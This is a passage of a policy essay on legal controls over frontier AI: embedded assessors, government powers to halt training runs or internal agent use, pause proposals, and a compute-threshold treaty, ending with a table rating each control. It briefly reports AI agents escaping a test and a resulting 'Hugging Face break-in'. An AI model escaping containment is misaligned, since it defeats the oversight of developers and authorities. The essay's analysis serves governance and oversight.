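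The planned effort of six people for four months, or 24 person-months, was nearly four times what METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic. If Meinke is right, the scope still left most of OpenAI's models and internal agents unexamined. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, which is a reason to define the minimum scope in law.

Voluntary assessors also have no authority to appeal to when a company disagrees with them. An assessor who saw the alert at OpenAI on 27 June could have urged staff to stop the run, but the staff could have refused. A legal duty would need to protect the assessors' access, let them report a serious concern directly to an authority and stop the company from replacing them with more agreeable assessors.

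### A power to halt training or internal use

Reports to an authority are of limited use if it can't act on them. Under the directive on micro-organisms, an authority that receives important new information about a risk can make a laboratory change its methods, suspend the work or end it. A similar power over AI could at first apply to a single training run or system. For example, an authority could order a company to stop a test that agents had escaped. That step is the one most likely to have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

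Stopping a training run for a few days is expensive but not ruinous, because the company can continue from its latest checkpoint. An inspector could confirm the halt from the data centre's records. Electricity use alone would not be enough to confirm it, since the company would probably run other jobs on the chips.

A halt to internal use is harder to verify. The same chips may serve both customers and the company's own agents, so shutting them all down would cut off customers too. An authority could instead order the company to revoke the agents' permissions, and could then check the access records. Staff might move the model to machines abroad, so the order would have to bind the company and its affiliates wherever they ran the model.

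A power like this can be abused. The order against Fable 5 had no published reasoning and no fixed standard for restoring access. A halt law could require written reasons and a quick appeal, and could make each order expire unless the authority renewed it. The AI Futures Project notes that a rule on computing power, applied equally to every frontier company, makes it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes.

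The group's most drastic domestic option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so they would keep their revenue but could not train models. The pause would not stop companies from generating large amounts of training data beforehand to use afterwards, or people from finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

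A milder version would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for improving its models. Auditors would need to check that the customers were real, because otherwise a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data back. The proposal would ban such purchases and training on customers' data.

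A national halt doesn't bind developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project answers that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some degree, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

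In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Verification is the difficult part because each country would want proof that the others had stopped.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely, have drafted a treaty for this. The United States and China would lead it, and it would have two thresholds:

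| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

The ban would begin at a hundredth of California's threshold, which is a quarter of the estimated computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will keep making smaller runs more powerful. It would also restrict research into such methods, which would be much harder to enforce because researchers can think of new methods without a data centre.

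Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, the limit above which training is banned, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, the threshold for needing approval. The chip rule would therefore protect the ban fairly well, but a small hidden group of chips could still be used for runs that need approval.

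At monitored sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of existing models. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools for this are not ready. A treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make a halt much less costly and governments more willing to agree to one.

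Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that companies can manage it with closer supervision, would reasonably prefer the narrower power to stop a single training run.

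### The controls against the five questions

The ratings below assume that a law sets the triggers and gives inspectors access to the relevant records. Without that access, most of the answers in the third column would be "no".

| Control | Can the authority know who is covered? | Does an observable event start the duty? | Can someone else check the company's claims? | Can the authority stop or punish a breach? | Could the activity move out of reach? |
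|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Mostly, from chip and data-centre records | Yes, the planned start of the run | Mostly, though small and distilled models escape | Yes, if the company has local assets | The next run could, but rarely one already under way |
| Trigger based on function | Only with a register of developers | Yes for new permissions, no for growing reliance | Yes, from access records | Yes, once someone detects it | Easily, unless the duty covers affiliates abroad |
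| Trigger based on computing use | Only with a register of developers | Yes, passing the limit | Yes, from usage records | Yes, once someone detects it | Easily, unless the count includes use abroad |
| Waiting period with filed hashes | Mostly, if developers also give notice of training | Yes, the filing, but a company may not file | Partly, since a hash does not reveal how staff use a model | Yes, but penalties come after the model has helped with research | Yes, though the hash still identifies a copy |
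| Waiting period with public release | Mostly, if developers also give notice of training | Yes, the release | Yes for the release, only partly for internal use | Yes, but penalties come after the model has helped with research | Yes, for the internal use |
| Embedded assessors | Yes, if the law names a class of developers | Yes, the start or loss of access | Yes, within the scope the assessors are given | Only if they can report to an authority with powers | Yes, to sites they cannot enter |
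| National power to halt | Mostly for training, less for internal use | Yes, the order | Yes for training, with difficulty for internal use | Yes, if the company has local assets | Yes, especially finished weights |
| International halt | Mostly, by tracking chips | Yes, exceeding a computing or chip limit | Only crudely with today's tools | Through member governments and sanctions | Only to countries outside the treaty or hidden sites |
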